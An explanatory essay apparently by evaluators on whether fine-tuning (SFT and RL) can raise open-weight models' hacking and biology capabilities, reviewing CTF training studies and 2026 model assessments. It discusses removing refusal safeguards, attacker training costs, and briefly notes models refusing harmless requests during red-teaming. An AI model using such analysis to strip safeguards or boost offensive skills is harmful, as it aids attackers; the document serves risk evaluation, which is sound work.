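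These results fit well with those of Sheng and colleagues. SFT on the untrained model's attempts hardly improved accuracy, while SFT on an RL-trained model's attempts recovered nearly all of the gain from RL. The quality of the examples seems to matter more than the training method.

Chaudhry's study is limited as evidence about dangerous capabilities because it covers only one small model and one kind of arithmetic puzzle, which requires no tools. On longer and harder puzzles, the RL models also often ran out of space before answering, so their advantage there is uncertain.

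### SFT on hacking exercises

Two studies from 2025 show how much SFT can improve a model's cybersecurity skills when a stronger open-weight model supplies the examples. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 9,464 attempts at CTF challenges, all simulated without running the challenges themselves. One copy of DeepSeek V3 acted as the competitor, and another simulated the computer's responses using a published solution. Some of those responses may have been wrong, since nothing checked them against a real system.

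The same researchers then built 658 working challenges, described in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempted the challenges, and the researchers kept 486 attempts that recovered the flag, at most two per challenge.

Both studies trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on the same 323 challenges. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter version found the flag in a single attempt.

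| Test | Challenges | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school level) | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (professional level) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All challenges | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

Cyber-Zero raised the number of solved challenges from 71 to 108, and CTF-Dojo raised it from 71 to 103. Smaller models also improved, with the 8-billion-parameter version rising from 13.3% to 23.2% with Cyber-Zero and from 13.3% to 18.9% with CTF-Dojo.

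CTF-Dojo achieved almost the same result as Cyber-Zero for the largest model with 95% fewer training examples, but it saved less compute than this suggests, because producing those examples took thousands of attempts. DeepSeek V3 alone made six attempts at each of the 658 challenges, or almost 4,000 in total, and Qwen3-Coder made more. Cyber-Zero generated three simulated attempts for each of 6,188 published solutions, or about 18,600. The papers don't give the total compute for either project, so this comparison doesn't match the two versions of SFT on compute, let alone match either with RL.

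The trained 32-billion-parameter models also did slightly better than DeepSeek V3, which scored 30.3% on the same challenges. A student trained with SFT can therefore outperform its teacher. One reason is that the student is trained only on selected attempts, which are better than the teacher's average attempt. The teachers also had published solutions to help with some attempts, so the examples included successes they might not have achieved otherwise.

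OpenAI did not have similar success when it trained gpt-oss to imitate another model's hacking attempts, perhaps because that model was not much better than gpt-oss. By contrast, DeepSeek V3 was well ahead of the Qwen3 models before they trained on its attempts, and led the largest of them by 8 points.

These gains can't be compared directly with those from the RL studies on small models because the starting models and tests differ too much. On Cybench, for example, Kong and colleagues used RL to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from three solved challenges to six, while Cyber-Zero used SFT to raise another model of that size from two to four. Both scores doubled, but the RL model had three attempts at each challenge and the SFT model had one. The RL study also started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1, and the two studies gave their models different tools.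 Even without these differences, a gap of one or two challenges out of 40 would be too small to show which method is better.

A fair comparison would train the same Qwen3 model with RL and with SFT on the 658 CTF-Dojo challenges, give each method the same number of GPU hours, including the time needed to produce the SFT examples, and use the same final test. Zhuo and colleagues call RL the natural next step for their project but did not try it in either study.

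### When each method has the advantage

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and RL in theory at exactly equal compute. In its simplified model, a learner makes a series of T yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, although some of the corrections are wrong. RL gives a reward only if every decision is right, which happens with probability P^T if each decision is right with probability P.

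With six decisions and P = 0.5, the learner earns a reward in only 1 of 64 attempts, and RL makes almost no progress at first. At P = 0.8, it earns one in about a quarter of attempts and learns much faster. SFT alone is therefore better on a small budget. RL alone is better on a larger one, because errors in the examples eventually stop SFT from improving. SFT followed by RL gives the best results. Patel and colleagues also found that SFT shortened the slow early stage of RL when they trained a real language model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics. Their other results come from equations for a far simpler learner, so the budget at which RL overtakes SFT can't be applied to real models.

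When a good teacher exists, copying it is probably the cheapest option. Experiments by DeepSeek and Thinking Machines support this, as do the security results. But an attacker's choice of teacher may be limited. Most of the closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused to write exploits, and Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on copying them. Open-weight teachers don't have these drawbacks, but if the model under test is already the best open-weight model, there is no better one to download. RL is therefore most important in tests of the strongest new releases, which are also most likely to add to what attackers can do.

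The case for RL is strongest when the model sometimes succeeds without help and there is no better model to copy. Chaudhry's results suggest that in this situation RL mainly makes the model more reliable. With 64 attempts at each puzzle, the untrained model already solved 98.0% of a sample of 100, and the RL models solved slightly fewer. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in chess. RL greatly improved the models' success on a single attempt at a puzzle but did little for their success within 16 attempts, except in the smallest model.

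Shen and colleagues also examined how likely the model was to choose each move. On easy puzzles, RL made the model more likely to choose good moves that it already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. An RL run can therefore add abilities that a test of the original model would probably miss, even if it mainly improves reliability.

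If the model never succeeds, RL has nothing to reinforce, and the usual remedy is to start with SFT. Normann and colleagues therefore used SFT to teach their small model enough about privilege escalation to succeed in a fair share of attempts, then used RL so that it could learn from its own attempts. *From SFT to RL* (2026) makes the same argument for training models to detect software flaws, where starting with SFT avoids many RL attempts that would earn no reward.

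Studies that use both stages usually report that RL improved on SFT. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), RL added 5.8 and 9.7 points on two tests of analysing security threats, and in the privilege escalation study it added 14 points. These results do not show that RL was the better use of money, because the final model had more training than the SFT model it was compared with, and the extra training alone could have produced the gain. A fair control would spend the cost of the RL stage on more SFT examples instead.

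There is some evidence that running SFT and RL as separate stages saves compute. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* compares SFT followed by RL with methods that mix the two throughout training. Separate stages gave better results and used less than half the compute of one mixed method (3.63 × 10^19 FLOPs against 8.76 × 10^19). This difference makes the result more convincing, because the better approach used less compute. However, the study only compares ways of combining SFT and RL, and doesn't test one against the other.

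None of these comparisons involves hazardous biology, where a model may fail because it lacks facts. According to Thinking Machines, RL is poorly suited to teaching facts. In one of its experiments, further training on the company's internal documents raised a model's score on questions about them from 18% to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. Training on a mixture of documents and ordinary conversations, followed by on-policy distillation from the original model, gave scores of 41% and 83%, respectively. The model could therefore learn new facts and keep most of its ability to follow instructions without any RL on the questions. An evaluator who uses only RL on biology tasks might miss this kind of gain.

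SFT in biology needs expert answers to copy, and RL may not avoid the expense of collecting them. The rubric rewards in the study by Gunjal and colleagues worked best when a model had a good reference answer to base the rubric on. Because the same answers could serve as SFT examples, evaluators could compare the two methods on harmless laboratory questions with one set of expert answers. The main extra cost would be a second training run.

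## How open-weight models released in 2026 were tested

Before judging how dangerous gpt-oss was, OpenAI trained it as an attacker might. There is little public evidence that developers did the same with the main open-weight models of 2026. The published assessments mostly describe tests of the released models or versions close to them.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Published tests of dangerous skills | Attacker-style training before testing |
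|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | Hacking, by the UK and US governments | None reported |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August | Hacking, by Z.ai and others | None reported, but its ordinary training included security tasks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October | Hacking, by Moonshot and the UK government | None reported |
| Beam | Reflection | November | Biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control | None reported in the risk assessment |
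| Ergo | Amazon | December | None among the launch benchmarks | None reported |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public institutions | 2026 | Manual tests covering weapons and hacking | None listed |

Some of these developers may have run worst-case tests privately. But outsiders can't use a private test to judge a release.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the main public evidence on the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment doesn't mention any further training of the model.

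One test was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models get credit for progress towards a full attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

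The other test was The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Average progress, which is more informative, was 17 steps for Kimi K3, 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

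UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access. The test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't extend to well-defended companies. The testers also ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the model's hosting setup.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so anti-refusal training would probably have added little. The assessment does not show how much practice on security tasks would have helped. RL might have improved the model's results more on the range, which it sometimes completed, than on arbitrary code execution, which it never achieved.

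### Beam

Reflection, a US company, assessed Beam much more broadly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model "Limited" in all four areas Reflection tracks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offense. A model rated Limited does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the range of threats, compared with similar open-weight models, so the rating describes marginal rather than absolute risk.

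The biology results show how much this matters. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on recent versions of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

| Test | Beam | Human expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 52.0% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
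| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |

Beam scored well above the experts on every test. On the last one it also beat all the other models, though it was only 0.3 points ahead of the runner-up, GLM-5.2. These scores might look alarming next to a fixed human baseline, but they look ordinary for an open model.

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory task. An expert graded the plans, but nobody carried them out. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

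Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model gave novices material help. Refusals may also have affected the comparison. On a separate set of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection used a pre-launch version of Beam in the trial and doesn't describe removing its refusals. If Beam's users did worse partly because it refused their requests, the result partly reflects a safeguard that anyone with the weights can remove.

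The hacking test has a similar weakness, because Reflection doesn't report how often Beam refused. The test consisted of 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the security company Irregular, ten of them long, multi-stage scenarios. The best models solved 31. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and none at expert level. Reflection calls this ability "competent but clearly bounded". Beam solved fewer easy challenges than most models, which solved all or nearly all of them, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. It may be erratic, or it may have refused some of the easy challenges, since Reflection trained it to refuse certain security requests.

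Beam's adversarial training made it harder to manipulate with prompts. In each round, Reflection looked for prompts that made the model give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, then added the successful ones to its training data. This doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the weights, and the assessment of the four risks describes no test of that. Even testing a version of Beam with only its refusals removed would have made the novice trial and the hacking scores much easier to interpret.

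### Ergo and Apertus 1.5

Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on December 1 with scores on 12 benchmarks of programming, science, machine learning and office work. None covered hacking or hazardous biology. Amazon may have run such tests, but the launch results give outsiders no direct evidence about Ergo's dangerous skills, before or after further training.

Ergo's programming scores are a reason to examine its hacking ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Ergo scored 46.2%, while GLM-5.3, which is much better known for hacking, scored 36.9%. Ergo therefore seems to have the general skills that gpt-oss lacked when it failed at hacking exercises. How well Ergo would use them in an attack is unknown, and the comparison with GLM-5.3 is limited because Z.ai gave that model security practice. Amazon also promotes open weights as a way for customers to adapt Ergo with their own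 data, so further training is part of its intended use.

Apertus 1.5 comes from a group led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) lists manual tests before release that covered weapons, offensive cybersecurity and other harms, but it doesn't list malicious fine-tuning. Its two models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and aren't meant to compete with the largest open-weight models, so there is less reason to spend heavily on a worst-case test.

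Apertus is more useful than the larger models for measuring how much general RL changes scores on security exercises. Xu and colleagues released the training data, the code and separate versions of the model from before and after RL, so anyone can test both versions and compare their scores. Testers can't make this comparison with only a model's final weights.

### General training as a source of hacking skill

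RL on ordinary work can make a model better at hacking. Programming and breaking into a network both require reading code, using a command line, recovering from errors and keeping track of a long task. Reflection excluded operational hacking material, such as collections of exploits, from Beam's training data, and the main RL run covered areas such as programming, mathematics and web search. Beam still did better on the CTF challenges than every other Western open-weight model in the comparison.

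Comparing the two Kimi models comes closer to an experiment on the effect of post-training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including RL across hundreds of subjects. In July, the UK and US testers placed Kimi K3 far below the leading closed models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model from June on three new cyber ranges with stronger defenses than earlier ones, though neither of these two models completed the hardest range.

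Moonshot achieved this while trying to limit the model's hacking skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the company measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Moving through a network and writing an exploit are different skills, so the UK result doesn't mean that the cut failed. A worst-case test would be especially useful here, to show how much training it takes to restore what Moonshot removed.

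*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's online service. The model never refused, and a successful run cost about $42.

GLM-5.3 is a less clear case. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, says it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Z.ai describes the hacking skills as emergent, which suggests that it did not target them in training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically had the model practice security tasks in controlled environments.

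eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own test. The UK and US testers had measured 24% for GLM-5.2. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two groups ran the test. Still, anyone who had judged the base model by GLM-5.2's score would have greatly underestimated what further training could get from it within a few months.

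### How much a smaller run could add to Beam

In Beam's main RL run, the model made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. Reflection reports that Beam's abilities kept improving as the company used more computing power, with "no sign of a plateau".

An attacker might be able to keep improving the model by continuing the run, but that would be expensive. If all the chips ran for the full four weeks, Reflection's run used about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $21 million at an illustrative price of $3 an hour. At the same cost per attempt, an attacker with $1 million could afford about 5 million attempts, or 5% as many as Reflection made.

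Suppose a score rises by 3 points each time the number of attempts doubles. An attacker who repeated Reflection's mixture of tasks in a small run, adding 5% to the total number of attempts, would gain only about 0.2 points, because a 5% increase is 0.07 of a doubling (log₂ 1.05).

An attacker would probably train on security tasks alone. If 5% of Reflection's attempts had been on security tasks, the attacker's 5 million attempts would double Beam's security practice and add 3 points under the same assumption. Reflection doesn't list security among the main subjects of the run, so Beam may have had much less practice than that, and the gain could be larger. But Beam may already have learned most of what matters from programming tasks, which would make the gain smaller. The size of the general run doesn't show which effect is stronger. Finding out would take a security run on Beam itself.

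The attacker would also need enough varied tasks with reliable checks. Five million attempts at OpenAI's 264 training challenges would be about 19,000 attempts at each, and the model would probably have learned all it could from them long before the end. For many attackers, the supply of such tasks may be a tighter limit than computing power.

Beam scored 4.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Amazon's tests, compared with 63.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lack of a plateau doesn't mean that Beam is close to the best open models. The quality of the base model and the choice of tasks matter as well as the number of attempts.

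### Epoch AI's estimates and the age of the gpt-oss result

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many security tests into a single index. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used this index to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between the closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

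Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI said that the gap had broadly held. In general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models on December 3 and Ergo 177 days, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

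These estimates describe how long downloadable models take to match a closed model's skill. They don't include any skill an attacker could add by training the downloadable model further. If security training added five points to GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's index, the model would match Claude Mythos Preview. The best closed-model scores rose by about 14 points between March and September, or a little over two a month, so five points is about two months of progress.

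GLM-5.3 could already do serious damage without such training. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied the period between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the model worked without human input in an offline test environment, and that the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. They think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed there. Security training might also work.

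These results make OpenAI's cybersecurity finding from August 2025 outdated. At that time, gpt-oss could not complete any cyber range, even after training on hacking exercises. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step range, and its testers did not report giving it any security training. The ranges were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but an attacker in late 2026 would have little reason to start with gpt-oss.

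OpenAI's result is still evidence about gpt-oss and how little one training run added to it, but it is now weak evidence of what attackers can do with open models in general. Later models give more support to Wallace and colleagues' diagnosis of weak general agent skills, because they became much better at hacking as those skills improved.

### Whether security-specific RL tests are still worth their cost

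The main argument against these tests is that their results may be out of date within months. Security training for a large model takes expert staff, good tasks and a lot of computing power. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro exactly three months after the UK and US governments published their assessment of Kimi K3. If the next general release will add more hacking skill than a tester's training run could, evaluators can get a decent forecast from what closed models could do six months earlier. They could then spend the money on better tools for the model, more attempts and harder cyber ranges.

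Model size strengthens this argument. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, and few testers or attackers could afford to train a model that large. Anti-refusal training also achieves less when models already refuse so little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

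The argument for the tests is that general training doesn't affect every model or skill equally. GLM-5.3 became the best open model at hacking after a developer gave it security practice, so such practice may still matter for a model that is already a good agent. Its effect is least certain for models like Beam and Ergo, which have had extensive general training but no security practice that their developers have reported. Marginal-risk ratings also depend on this effect. If two models score the same but only one has had security practice, the other may have more room to improve, and a comparison of the released versions would miss that.

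A useful test also need not cost millions of dollars. Normann and colleagues spent about $121 on the final training runs for a small model that became very good at one kind of attack. Evaluators could start with a modest run on a larger model and pay for a longer one only if scores rise quickly.

The argument against testing is weaker in biology. In Reflection's comparison, Kimi K3 and the older Kimi K2.6 both scored 50.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test. GLM-5.2 had the highest score, 56.4%, while GLM-5.3, which has the same base model and is much better at hacking, scored below 52%. The extra post-training brought no visible gain in virology. The test has only 107 questions, so the drop could be noise, but a large improvement would probably have shown up. Evaluators can't assume that they can judge what a model could learn about biology from general progress, so they may still learn something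 new by training it on the subject.

In cybersecurity, testers with enough computing power could compare the approaches directly by giving Kimi K3 a short RL run on security tasks and measuring it against K3.1 Pro, which has the same base and far more general RL. If the short run closed much of the gap, testing only released versions would miss how much more dangerous a model can become with little extra training. If it barely helped, evaluators would have a good reason to spend their money elsewhere. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro, which complicates the comparison, so the testers should score cyber ranges and exploit writing separately.
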